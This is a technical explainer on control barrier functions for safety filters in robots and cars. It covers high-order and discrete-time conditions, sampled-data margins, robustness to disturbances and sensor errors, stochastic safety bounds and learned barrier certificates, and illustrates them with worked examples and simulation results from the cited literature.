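The method also requires the input to affect the last function in the chain at every state. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example in which the input is multiplied by −z₁, where z₁ is a state variable. At z₁ = 0 the input has no effect, and the condition fails for every choice of class K functions. In *High-order Barrier Functions*, Tan, Shaw Cortez and Dimarogonas (2021) modify the original function so that the relative degree can vary within the safe set, and prove that the resulting controller is locally Lipschitz. Their proof of invariance also avoids Xiao and Belta's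 assumption that solutions exist for all time.

### Passively safe systems

A system is *passively safe* with respect to a set if it stays in the set when the input is zero. The most common examples are *driftless* systems, which stand still unless the controller moves them, such as the *single integrator*, a point with x' = u. With zero input, a driftless system has h' = 0, which satisfies the barrier condition everywhere in the set. Any candidate therefore meets the input condition on such a system, and designers don't have to compute braking distances.

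Many experiments with robot arms use a driftless model too. A fast inner controller makes each joint follow a commanded velocity, and the safety filter treats this velocity as the input. The model ignores that the real arm has mass and can't change its velocity instantly. Such an experiment can support a claim about slow arms with good inner controllers. Kim objects to papers that state a theorem for general systems and then test it only on a driftless one, where the difficult hypothesis holds automatically.

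Kim compared both kinds of system in simulation. In each trial, a robot had to reach a goal in a 10-by-10-metre area with ten round obstacles, and each setting had 100 trials with random starts and goals. Some controllers used the barrier condition, while others used a naive rule that only checks whether the robot's predicted position one or two time steps ahead is collision-free, with each step lasting 0.01 seconds.

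For the single integrator and a three-joint arm with velocity inputs, the collision rate was 0% with the barrier condition at every gain (the constant in a linear α) from 1 to 5. It was also 0% with the naive rule, so these tests can't show that the barrier function improved safety.

With the double integrator, the naive rule led to collisions in 87% to 93% of trials, depending on the top speed. The robot could brake at up to 5 m/s², so from 1 m/s it needed 10 centimetres to stop, but it travelled only 2 centimetres in two time steps. By the time the rule detected a collision, the robot could no longer avoid it. Kim recorded no trial in which the naive program lacked a solution, so the solver gave no warning.

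Kim then used a high-order barrier function on the double integrator, with the same gain at both steps of the chain. With a gain of 1 or 2, no trial at any top speed from 1 to 5 m/s ended in a collision, and the program always had a solution. For higher gains, each table entry gives the percentage of trials with a collision, followed by the percentage in which the program had no solution.

| Gain | Top speed 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
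|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 / 0 | 31 / 0 | 33 / 4 | 32 / 6 | 30 / 5 |
| 4 | 17 / 0 | 68 / 1 | 68 / 4 | 63 / 5 | 60 / 8 |
| 5 | 50 / 1 | 80 / 1 | 82 / 2 | 77 / 2 | 74 / 7 |

With the same formula for h, the collision rate ranged from 0 to 82%, depending on the gain and the top speed. In most of the trials with a collision, the program always had a solution. The theorem rules out these collisions if all its hypotheses hold, so another hypothesis must have failed. Kim doesn't trace the causes, but one may be that the simulation moves in steps while the theorem assumes continuous time.

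Kim acknowledges that the lack of collisions at gains of 1 and 2 doesn't prove that these gains are valid. The wall problem shows how an invalid function can pass such a test. Suppose the braking limit is 5 m/s², the gain is 2, and a body coasts towards the wall at 5 m/s from far away. The filter starts to brake at 5 metres and never needs more than 3.7 m/s², so every such run succeeds. But the set also contains a state that these runs never reach, 2.5 metres from the wall at 5 m/s, where the condition requires 10 m/s², twice the limit.

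### A filter in a moving crowd

If the obstacles move, even a driftless robot may not be passively safe, because h can fall while the robot stands still. The rate of change of h then includes a term for the obstacles' motion, which the controller can't influence. Safety therefore depends on assumptions about how fast the obstacles move and on whether the robot can get out of their way.

Kim tested this with a simulated robot that moves among 10 to 20 moving obstacles and can change its velocity instantly. Two neural networks learned to steer it by trial and error. One received an ordinary reward, and the other also lost reward whenever it violated the barrier condition. Kim ran each network alone and with a barrier-function filter that corrected its commands, for 500 episodes per setting. With 20 obstacles, the collision rates were:

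| Training | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| Barrier condition in the reward | 15.6% | 9.8% |

Without the filter, training made a difference of 19 episodes out of 500, which could be due to chance. The filter prevented more collisions, but about one episode in ten still ended in a collision. Kim suggests that constraints from several obstacles can conflict when the robot's speed is limited, and that updating the filter every 0.1 seconds adds further errors.

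Kim calls the network trained with a penalty for violations *safety-informed* rather than safe. The penalty discourages violations, but the network can still commit one if the expected reward outweighs the penalty. Even a system that has passed a million trials may still fail the next one if nobody has proved that its set is invariant.

### How to find a valid function

For systems with few state variables, engineers can compute the largest safe set using *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. This method solves a partial differential equation over the whole state space to find every state from which some permitted series of inputs avoids failure. The amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of variables. At 100 grid points per variable, the body at the wall, which has two variables, needs 10,000 points. A rigid body that flies freely has twelve variables (position, orientation and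 their rates of change) and needs 10²⁴ points.

*Sum-of-squares programming* uses algebra instead of a grid. A sum of squared polynomials can't be negative, so a computer can prove that an expression is never negative by writing it as such a sum. The dynamics and the rule must be polynomials or be approximated by them. In the 2019 overview, Ames and colleagues describe how to search for h this way. Standard solvers can't handle the problem directly because h is multiplied by other unknowns, so the search holds some unknowns fixed while it solves for the rest, then swaps them. The safe set it finds may be smaller than necessary. Agrawal and Panagou note that this method, like reachability, scales poorly with the number of state variables.

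The overview also describes how to construct h from a fallback manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve. Let ρ be a function that is zero or positive when the system breaks no rule. For each state, h is the lowest value that ρ would take if the system switched to the fallback now and kept to it. Under mild conditions, this h is a valid CBF because the fallback is always a permitted input. In the wall example, ρ is p and the fallback is full braking, so h is p − v²/2, the function found above by hand. If h has no formula, the filter must simulate the fallback and estimate how its outcome changes with each state variable, which takes a lot of computation in large systems. The safe set also depends on the fallback, so a poor manoeuvre gives a small set.

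Agrawal and Panagou start from a candidate and shrink its set until the input limits suffice. They first define

b₁(x) = the lowest value of h'(x, u) + α₀(h(x)) over all permitted inputs u

Where b₁ is zero or positive, even the worst permitted input can't make h fall too fast. A controller that keeps b₁ from becoming negative therefore does the same for h. If no controller can do this, they repeat the step with b₁ in place of h, and so on. The procedure succeeds once every state where all the functions so far are zero or positive has a permitted input that keeps the last function from becoming negative. They call this last function an *input-constrained control barrier function*. If the input doesn't appear in h', the first step gives the same function as Xiao and Belta's chain.

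In the example x' = x + u, with h = 2 − x and α₀(h) = 2h, one step of the procedure gives b₁ = 3 − 3x. The condition b₁ ≥ 0 gives the set x ≤ 1, which is the largest set in which a controller can keep the state. The result depends on α₀. With α₀(h) = h, the set shrinks to x ≤ 0.5, which is smaller than necessary. With α₀(h) = 3h, the set is x ≤ 1.25, but no controller can keep the state in it, so the procedure needs another step.

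Agrawal and Panagou applied two steps to cruise control, with acceleration and braking limited to 0.25g and a leader at constant speed. They compared the resulting filter with a standard one that used h = D − 1.8v and had its output cut off at the same limit. The standard filter began to brake after 5.0 seconds, reached the limit at 5.9 seconds, and let the car leave the safe set. The new filter began to brake at 2.9 seconds and kept the car inside. A numerical search over the set found that the barrier condition holds with a margin of at least 2.33. But the search is non-convex, so an ordinary solver may miss the worst state, and its answer is weaker evidence than an algebraic proof. They also applied the method to a simulated spacecraft, described by five state variables, that had to approach a rotating station within a narrow cone.

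In *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees for Safety*, Rabiee and Hoagg (2023) treat the input limits as barrier functions. They add the controller's state to the system's state, so that a limit on the input becomes a limit on the enlarged state. They then use a smooth approximation of the minimum to combine the input limits and the safety rules into a single barrier function. They show that the resulting optimisation is feasible and keeps the state in the combined safe set, and they demonstrate the method on a ground robot.

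Designers using these methods must still choose some things by hand, such as the fallback, the class K functions or the form of the polynomial. Agrawal and Panagou picked the class K functions for the cruise controller arbitrarily and left an automated search to future work. Kim reports that for systems with many variables, practitioners often choose a candidate by intuition and then adjust the gains.

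## How does the proof work when time moves in steps?

The proofs so far apply to a state that changes continuously. But a computer program changes its data in steps, and a digital controller often predicts a machine's state only from one measurement to the next. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017) extended control barrier functions to such systems in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems* and applied them to a two-legged robot walking among moving obstacles.

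The dynamics are now a rule xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), which gives the next state from the current state and input. Since there is no rate of change to limit, the condition compares h before and after the step:

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) h(xₖ), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

The function h is a *discrete-time control barrier function* if, at every state in the safe set, some allowed input satisfies this condition. The pure number γ is the largest fraction by which h may fall in one step. With γ = 1, one step may take the system to the boundary of the safe set.

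### The proof by induction

Induction proves a statement for every step by proving it at the start and then showing that each step preserves it.

- Base case: the system starts in the safe set, so h(x₀) ≥ 0.
- Inductive step: suppose h(xₖ) ≥ 0. Since γ is at most 1, (1 − γ)h(xₖ) is also zero or positive. The condition puts h(xₖ₊₁) at or above this number, so h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ 0.

So h is never negative at any step. Applying the condition k times in a row also gives a lower limit:

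h(xₖ) ≥ (1 − γ)^k h(x₀)

Suppose a program pays bills from an account that holds 1,000 euros. Let h be the balance in thousands of euros, so h(x₀) = 1, and let γ = 0.2. Each payment can then be at most a fifth of the current balance, so the first can be at most 200 euros. After ten payments, h is at least 0.8^10 ≈ 0.107, so the account still holds at least 107 euros. A fixed limit of 200 euros per payment would let five payments empty the account.

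γ can't exceed 1 because h could then become negative in a step that satisfies the inequality. If γ were 1.5, for example, the factor 1 − γ would be −0.5, and h could fall from 1 to −0.5.

The induction uses no derivatives, so it doesn't need the continuous-time proof's assumptions about the gradient of h or about unique solutions. Freire and Nicotra (2023), in *Systematic Design of Discrete-time Control Barrier Functions using Maximal Output Admissible Sets*, point out that h doesn't have to be differentiable. A designer can therefore combine several rules by taking the minimum of their functions, even though the minimum has corners.

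In continuous time, Nagumo's theorem only needs a condition on the boundary of the set. In discrete time, a step can take the system from deep inside the set to a state outside it without touching the boundary, so every state in the set must have an input that keeps the next state in the set. Freire and Nicotra show that this requirement, which is the condition with γ = 1, is necessary and sufficient for a controller to exist that keeps the system in a closed set. A smaller γ makes the system approach the boundary more slowly but may leave some states without a permitted input.

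### What the induction needs

The base case must be true, so the proof doesn't apply if the account is already overdrawn. Even then, as in continuous time, the condition can steer a system back towards its safe set. Usevitch, Paredes Salazar and Goel (2025) prove in *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* that the system approaches the set exponentially if the condition also holds outside it.

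The filter must also predict the next state correctly for every transition that can occur. If the bank charges a fee that the filter's model leaves out, the real balance after a payment is lower than the one the filter checked. When a disturbance such as wind affects the next state, *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) requires an input that satisfies the condition for every disturbance within known bounds. If the disturbance has no known bounds, the guarantee usually holds only with some probability, as in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

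Prediction can be exact when the whole process runs on a computer. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) describes a filter for models that turn random noise into an image or a robot's path over many small steps. The computer draws the noise for each step before the filter computes its correction, so the filter can calculate exactly where the step will end. A filter on a physical machine can't do this, because disturbances such as gusts of wind can't be measured before they happen.

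A permitted input must exist at each step. The account always has one, because the program can pay nothing. This is harder to guarantee for machines with momentum. Freire and Nicotra simulate a body on a line that must stay within 1 unit of the centre, with limited acceleration, while its controller steers towards a point at 1.1. They had to tune γ to 0.42 to keep a filter with ordinary candidate functions solvable, and from other starting states the filter could still reach a step with no permitted input.

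Their own method starts from a simple controller that can bring the body to rest at any chosen target. It uses the set of all states from which this controller, heading for some fixed target, would obey every limit forever. In each of these states, the simple controller's input is permitted and leads to another state in the set. The filter therefore always has a solution, by the same induction that proves safety. The filter took 1.4 milliseconds per step on average, compared with 2.7 for a controller that plans several steps ahead.

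Finally, every change of state must go through the check. If a second program withdraws money from the same account between two checks, the balance can become negative even though each payment the filter approved was within its limit.

### Why a true property may not be inductive

Computer scientists call a property an *inductive invariant* if it holds in every starting state and every step from a state with the property preserves it. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2025) describes the barrier certificates of the first section as inductive invariants written as functions. It also notes that a property can hold in every state a system reaches without being inductive.

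Su, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *CIll*, give an example from chip design. At every clock tick, a small circuit receives three numbers a, b and c, and updates six registers, all of which start at zero:

r1 = a + b, r2 = c
r3 = a + c, r4 = b
d1 = r1 + r2, d2 = r3 + r4

The last line uses the values that r1 to r4 had before the tick. The designer wants to prove that d1 always equals d2, which is true because both are the sum of the same three numbers. But if r1 is 1 and all other registers are 0, d1 equals d2 now, and after the next tick d1 is 1 and d2 is 0. The circuit never reaches this state, but an inductive step that assumes only d1 = d2 can't rule it out. Such a state is called a *counterexample to induction*.

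The remedy is to prove a stronger property by adding the equation r1 + r2 = r3 + r4 to the original one. The added equation holds at the start, and it holds after every tick because both sides then equal a + b + c. It excludes the troublesome state, and the two equations together are inductive. For larger systems, engineers repeatedly look for a counterexample to induction, work out why the system can't reach it, and add that reason to the property, until no counterexamples are left.

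The wall problem in the previous section called for the same kind of strengthening, from p ≥ 0 to p ≥ v²/2.

Another method, *k-induction*, assumes that the property held in the last k states instead of only the last one. For the circuit, k = 2 is enough. After one tick, the registers satisfy r1 + r2 = r3 + r4 whatever they contained before, so the next tick makes d1 and d2 equal.

Programs called model checkers can search for a strengthened property automatically. A widely used algorithm, IC3, builds the property from conditions on single bits. The number of conditions needed to express r1 + r2 = r3 + r4 this way grows exponentially with the width of the registers. Su and colleagues instead give the design and the counterexample to a language model, which proposes an extra equation for the model checker to test. A wrong proposal wastes time but can't lead to a false proof, because the checker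 accepts only properties it has proved. They used this method to prove that two processor cores, NERV and PicoRV32, comply with the RISC-V instruction set specification, which earlier model checkers had not managed. The proof replaced multiplication and division with simpler operations.

### A continuous condition checked at intervals

A car or robot moves continuously, but its computer measures the state at intervals and usually holds the input constant in between. So the continuous-time condition h' ≥ −α(h) can hold at every measurement and still fail between measurements.

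The point with x' = u must stay at x ≥ 0, with h = x and α(h) = 3h. The input u = −3x satisfies the condition with equality. If the controller updated this input continuously, the point would follow e^(−3t) from x = 1 and never reach zero. If the controller instead measures x = 1 and holds u = −3 for 0.5 seconds, the point passes zero after a third of a second and ends at −0.5. If the controller holds the input for only 0.1 seconds, the point ends at 0.7.

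Each interval of length T multiplies x by 1 − 3T, so the point stays on the safe side as long as T is at most 1/3. Gadginmath and colleagues state the general form of this limit for any linear α(h) = ah. The stepwise condition then has the factor 1 − aT, and the induction works only if aT ≤ 1.

The discrete-time condition avoids this mistake because it uses the state at the end of the interval. With T = 0.5 it requires x + 0.5u ≥ (1 − γ)x, or u ≥ −2γx. At x = 1, a filter would replace an input of −3 with −2 or a gentler input, depending on γ, and the point would not pass zero.

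However, this condition does not cover the time between measurements. A drone that flies at 10 m/s and measures its position every 0.1 seconds covers a metre per interval. It could be in front of a thin pole at one measurement and behind it at the next, with h positive both times. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) mentions such brief violations as a reason to use a stronger condition.

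### Keeping a machine safe between measurements

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, add a margin to the barrier condition that covers whatever can change before the next measurement. One of their margins multiplies the interval T by the highest speed at which the state can move and by a bound on how quickly the terms of the condition change as it moves. Another uses the second derivative of h. If h'' can't be lower than −η during the interval, the controller must choose an input with

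h'(xₖ, uₖ) ≥ −(γ/T) h(xₖ) + ½Tη

At a time τ after the measurement, h is then at least

(1 − γτ/T) h(xₖ) + ½ητ(T − τ)

Both terms are zero or positive for every τ from 0 to T, so h can't become negative between measurements. The next interval starts from a safe state, and induction extends the result to all later times.

The margins keep the system from using all of its safe set. Suppose a point can move at a speed of at most 1 and must stay between −1 and 1, so h = 1 − x² and η = 2. With T = 0.1 and γ = 1, the condition forbids outward motion once h is below 0.01, which happens when the point is more than 0.995 from 0. Doubling the interval raises this limit to 0.04. With the first kind of margin and T = 0.1, the limit is above 0.2 for every linear α, so the point has to stop before it reaches 0.9. In simulations by Breeden and colleagues, the new margins let a wheeled robot and a spacecraft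 complete tasks that they could not complete with an older, larger margin.

These methods assume that the input appears in the first derivative of h. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) applies a similar bound to the second derivative of the last function in a high-order chain. It also applies the bound to rules that change over time. The extra term in its condition is proportional to the time between measurements, so it shrinks to zero as measurements become more frequent.

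One can also add a margin to the stepwise condition. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) uses a constant margin δ, large enough to keep the system safe between the computer's measurements as well as at them. The work on ship cranes extends the method to moving obstacles and uncertain dynamics.

A designer may instead measure more often and accept a small error. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that if the error from holding the input is small enough, the system stays in a slightly enlarged version of the safe set. If the designer makes the original set slightly smaller than necessary, the enlarged set still contains only acceptable states. Engineers also often have no exact formula for the state at the end of an interval. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) uses approximate formulas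 and again keeps the system within a slightly enlarged set.

A program whose data change only through checked operations needs none of these margins, because nothing happens between its steps.

### Why the optimisation becomes harder

In continuous time, the filter can solve a quadratic program because u appears in h' only to the first power, whatever the shape of h. The stepwise condition instead contains h(f(x, u)), with the input inside h, so any curvature of h also curves the boundary of the set of permitted inputs.

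Suppose a robot moves in a plane by xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ and must stay outside a circle of radius 1 around the origin, so h = ‖x‖² − 1. It is at (−2, 0), and γ = 1. The inputs (2, 1) and (2, −1) take it to (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both inputs are permitted, since these points lie on the circle. But the input halfway between them, (2, 0), takes the robot to the centre of the obstacle. The set of permitted inputs is therefore not *convex*, because a convex set contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. In continuous time, the same robot at the same place has h' = −4u₁, so the condition only limits how fast it moves to the right. The permitted inputs then fill one side of a straight line, which is a convex set.

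If the robot's controller proposes (2, 0), all inputs that end on the circle are equally close to the proposal. A tiny change in the proposal can then move the filter's answer from one side of the obstacle to the other. Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2026) explain in *Convex Safety Filtering via Spectral Selection for Nonconvex Safe Sets* that a solver searching for the best input overall takes a long time, while one searching only nearby may return an input that violates the constraint. Agrawal and Sreenath had already found that their filter needed a general nonlinear program, which under certain conditions simplifies to one with quadratic constraints. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) notes that the problem can arise even when the dynamics are linear.

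The set of permitted inputs is convex if f is linear in u and h is concave, meaning the graph of h never bends upwards. When the safe set is a convex region with flat sides, each side gives one linear constraint on u, so Freire and Nicotra get an ordinary quadratic program. The region around an obstacle isn't convex, so several recent methods use only a convex part of it at each step.

Usevitch and colleagues find the point of the obstacle closest to the robot and draw a line through it, perpendicular to the direction from that point to the robot, with a small buffer. The robot's next state must be on its side of this line. For a robot at (−2, 0), the next position must be to the left of x = −1. This excludes the safe points (0, 1) and (0, −1), but the filter draws a new line at every step as the robot moves.

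For an obstacle with flat sides, Paredes Salazar and colleagues avoid searching for the closest point. A robot is outside such an obstacle if it is beyond at least one of the sides. Their filter picks the side that the robot is furthest beyond and applies the stepwise condition only to that side. The chosen side may change between steps, but the induction still holds because every step ends in a safe state.

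In *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Dirckx and colleagues (2026) describe the free space instead of the obstacles. In each cycle, their controller computes a convex polygon of free space around the robot and requires all the robot's corners to stay inside it. The number of constraints depends on the number of robot corners and polygon sides, not on the number of obstacles. With many obstacles, a method that treats each one separately took up to 91 times as much computing time. Their controller ran ten times per second on a real robot's onboard computer.

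Non-convexity makes it hard to find the closest permitted input, but a filter can still check a proposed input by computing h(f(x, u)) once and comparing it with (1 − γ)h(x). A filter that only allows or blocks proposals needs no solver, and one with a short list of possible replacements can test each in turn.

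## What is left of the guarantee when the model or the sensors are wrong?

To compute h(f(x, u)), a filter needs the current state x and a model f that predicts the next state. On a real machine, the measured state and the model both contain errors. The radar measurement of the gap may be off, or the road may slope where the model has it flat. The invariance proof then applies to a slightly different system from the one on the road. How much engineers can still prove depends on what they know about the error, especially whether they know its maximum size.

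### Disturbances with a known maximum

Suppose the car from the first section follows its leader down a 1% slope that its filter's model leaves out. Gravity adds about 0.1 m/s² to the car's acceleration. Since h = D − 1.8v, h falls faster than the filter calculates, by 0.18 metres per second. The filter keeps the calculated rate at or above −γh, so the true rate satisfies

h' ≥ −γh − 0.18 = −γ(h + 0.18/γ)

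The quantity h + 0.18/γ therefore satisfies the ordinary barrier condition and never becomes negative, so h can drop below zero but not below −0.18/γ. With γ = 1 per second, the car can come 18 centimetres too close. With γ = 0.1 per second, it can come 1.8 metres too close, ending up 16.2 metres instead of 18 metres behind a leader moving at 10 m/s. A larger γ reduces the overshoot but makes the car brake later and harder.

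Xu and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for systems where the barrier condition holds in a region somewhat larger than the safe set. If the disturbance is small enough, the system stays in a set h ≥ −ε and returns to it after being slightly outside. The number ε grows with the maximum size of the disturbance and is zero when there is none. If the disturbance vanishes on the boundary of the safe set and is small enough just outside it, even the original set remains invariant. The theorem shows that a suitable ε exists but doesn't give a formula for it.

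Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, call a system *input-to-state safe* if, for every disturbance of the input up to some size, it stays in a set that is larger than the safe set by an amount depending on that size. They also show that a controller can keep a system safe without making it input-to-state safe. In their example, x follows x' = −x + x²u and must stay at or below 2. An input of zero is safe, because x then decays towards zero. But if a disturbance adds 1 to the input when x = 2, then x' = −2 + 4 = 2, so x passes the limit and grows to infinity within 0.7 units of time. This happens because the factor x² multiplies the disturbance, so the disturbance's effect on h has no maximum.

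They fix this by adding L_g h, which is −x² here, to the controller's input, so the correction is strongest where the disturbance has the most effect. With disturbances of at most 1, they can prove that x never exceeds 2.25. This bound is cautious, because at x = 2 the corrected system has x' = −14 even with the disturbance, so x doesn't pass 2.

Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, divide the added term by a constant ε₀ and give a formula for the overshoot. For disturbances of at most δ, the true rate satisfies

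h' ≥ −α(h) + ‖L_g h‖²/ε₀ − ‖L_g h‖δ

Whatever the value of ‖L_g h‖, the last two terms add up to at least −ε₀δ²/4. With α(h) = γh, the system therefore stays in the set

h ≥ −ε₀δ² / (4γ)

In Alan and colleagues' example, δ = 3 and γ = 1, so h can fall to −2.25 with ε₀ = 1 but only to −0.225 with ε₀ = 0.1. The smaller ε₀ also makes the controller much more cautious. The undisturbed system comes to rest at h = 1 without the added term, at h = 2 with the term and ε₀ = 1, and at h = 11 with the term and ε₀ = 0.1. They therefore let ε₀ grow with h, which makes the correction strong near the boundary and weak far inside the set. They used this version to design a cruise controller for a heavy truck. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the version with a constant maximum disturbance to humanoid robots.

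If no overshoot is acceptable, engineers can tighten the condition in advance. For the slope, the filter would require h' ≥ −γh + 0.18, so the true rate would satisfy the ordinary condition and h would never become negative. On a flat road, however, the car with γ = 0.1 would follow 1.8 metres further back than necessary.

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, combine both approaches by requiring

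h' ≥ −α(h) + k₁‖L_g h‖ + k₂‖L_g h‖²

If the disturbance is at most k₁, the original safe set stays invariant. For a larger disturbance δ and α(h) = γh, the system stays in the set h ≥ −(δ − k₁)²/(4γk₂). With γ, k₁ and k₂ all equal to 1, a disturbance of 0.8 can't push the system out of its safe set, and a disturbance of 2 can lower h no further than −0.25. The term with k₁ alone would guarantee nothing for disturbances above k₁, and the term with k₂ alone would protect only a set larger than the original. If the input has no limits, some input satisfies the tightened condition wherever h is a control barrier function. If the input is limited, engineers have to check again that such an input exists.

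### Errors in the measured state

In the earlier example with a gap of 38 metres, the filter calculated h = 5.6 and braked the car at 1.33 m/s². If the radar can overstate the gap by up to a metre, the true h may be only 4.6. To be safe for every gap that fits the measurement, the filter has to use 4.6, which raises the required braking to 1.89 m/s².

The filter also evaluates L_f h and L_g h at the measured state, so these can be wrong too. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin for all these errors. Let x̂ be the measured or estimated state and δ its greatest possible distance from the true one. The condition is then

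L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ δ(A + B + C‖u‖)

The constants A, B and C limit how quickly L_f h, α(h) and L_g h change with the state. A stronger input needs a larger margin because the input's exact effect on h is uncertain. Where ‖L_g h(x̂)‖ is less than δC, strengthening the input raises the required margin by more than it can raise h', so the condition may have no solution even where the ordinary one has. Cosner and colleagues demonstrated the method on a Segway that estimated its state with an onboard stereo camera.

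Nanayakkara and colleagues also use their tightened condition to handle state errors. A controller that receives x̂ instead of x applies a slightly wrong input, which has the same effect as a disturbance. If the controller is continuous and the system stays in a bounded region, a small state error causes only a small input error. Engineers can therefore build this filter without knowing δ, but they need δ to calculate which set the system stays in. Raising k₁ and k₂ helps only up to a point, because higher values make the controller react more sharply to small changes in x̂.

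They tested this on a simulated robot in a corridor, with a target path that ran partly outside the corridor. The simulated error always made the robot appear further inside its safe set than it was. With an error of 0.1, h became negative under the ordinary filter and under one that used only the k₂ term. Filters with both terms kept h positive up to a larger error. But with k₁ = k₂ = 2 and an error of 0.1, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and did not follow the target path.

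### Random noise without a maximum

Engineers often model gusts and sensor noise with a normal distribution, which makes disturbances of any size possible. Suppose that at every step, wherever the system is, the noise has at least a 0.1% chance of pushing it out of its safe set. The chance of staying in the set for 1,000 steps is then at most 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and the system is certain to leave eventually. A guarantee for such a system can only give a probability of staying safe for a limited time.

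One bound uses the stepwise condition from the previous section but requires it only on average. Suppose h never exceeds a number B, and in every state the expected value of h after the next step is at least (1 − γ)h. Then

P(the system leaves within K steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − γ)^K h(x₀)/B

*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) presents bounds of this type, which approach 1 as time passes and depend on the initial fraction h(x₀)/B. The proof uses Ville's inequality, which applies to a quantity that is never negative and whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. The chance that such a quantity ever rises above λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. Here the quantity at step k is B − (1 − γ)^(K−k) h(xₖ). It starts at B − (1 − γ)^K h(x₀) and exceeds B exactly when h is negative, so setting λ = B gives the bound. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control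 Barrier Functions* (2023) bases its proof on the same kind of quantity.

Suppose the account from the previous section, which starts at 1,000 euros, can never hold more than that. With γ = 0.2, the strict condition leaves at least 107 euros after ten payments. If the condition holds only on average, the upper bound on the chance that the account is overdrawn by then is 89%. The actual risk can be close to that. For example, if each step has a chance of just under 20% of overdrawing the account by a cent and otherwise leaves the balance unchanged, the average condition holds and the risk over ten steps is close to 89%. With γ = 0.01, the bound is 9.6% for ten steps, 63% for a hundred and more than 99.9% for a thousand.

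*Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) bounds the probability that a continuously moving system leaves the safe set within a limited time, and derives controllers that keep this probability below a chosen level. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) incorrectly claims to prove that a controller satisfying a stochastic version of h' ≥ −h keeps the system safe forever with probability 1. Several other papers relied on this result before *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (2023) disproved it with a counterexample.

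A point moving along a line under random noise alone illustrates the problem. Let h = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is above −h everywhere inside the set, so the condition holds. But if the point starts at x = 1 and the noise has unit strength, it has a 32% probability of crossing zero within one unit of time, and it eventually crosses with probability 1. The 2020 paper also has a theorem for reciprocal barrier functions, which the counterexample doesn't refute. But that theorem's proof uses the same technique, and the 2023 letter leaves open whether the technique works there.

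### Barrier functions learned from samples

When nobody can write down a suitable h, engineers can train a neural network to compute one. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, train one network for h and another for the controller, using 20,000 sample states. They add a penalty for each unsafe sample where h isn't negative, each sample in the desired safe region where h is negative, and each sample from which the controller's next step violates the stepwise condition. An optimiser adjusts the networks to reduce the total penalty.

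Training yields only a candidate, in Kim's sense. The total penalty can be small while some samples still violate the condition. Even if the total is zero, the condition may fail at states between the samples, and a single violation there may let the system leave its set.

Mulagaleti and Del Prete therefore check the trained function separately. They require each sample to satisfy the stepwise condition with a margin δ:

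h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)h + δ

Let L_h be an upper limit on how quickly h changes from one state to another, and L_f the same for the next state under the trained controller. Each sample then covers all states within a certain distance of it, because the margin can't disappear over a short distance. The method certifies a slightly weaker condition, with a constant β in place of γ and no margin. The permitted distance is

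(δ + (β − γ)h) / (L_h(L_f + 1 − β))

This distance grows with h, so the samples can be further apart deep inside the set. In an example with two state variables and β = 0.4, the allowed distance rises from about 0.003 near the boundary to about 0.04 in the innermost layer. Checking the set in 32 layers took 273,676 samples and 15 seconds. With the same spacing everywhere, the check would have needed 2,788,210 samples.

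As with the grids of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Six variables would need on the order of 10¹⁹ points at the uniform check's spacing. Random samples can replace the grid, but the result holds only with a chosen confidence, and the required number still grows exponentially.

If the grid is complete and the values of L_h and L_f are correct, the certificate proves that the modelled system never leaves the certified set. The proof requires an exact model but no other assumption about future data. However, Mulagaleti and Del Prete suggest estimating L_f by comparing many pairs of sampled states and taking the fastest change found. This gives a lower bound on L_f, but the theorem needs an upper bound. If the system changes faster somewhere between the samples, the grid is too coarse and the proof fails.

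### Learned models and conformal prediction

If the model is learned from data, engineers can estimate its error from further data. *Conformal prediction* turns a list of past errors into a limit for the next one. For example, engineers can test a model on 2,000 predictions from data not used in its training, then sort the errors from smallest to largest. The next error has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the 1,901st, provided that the old errors and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The errors needn't follow any particular distribution.

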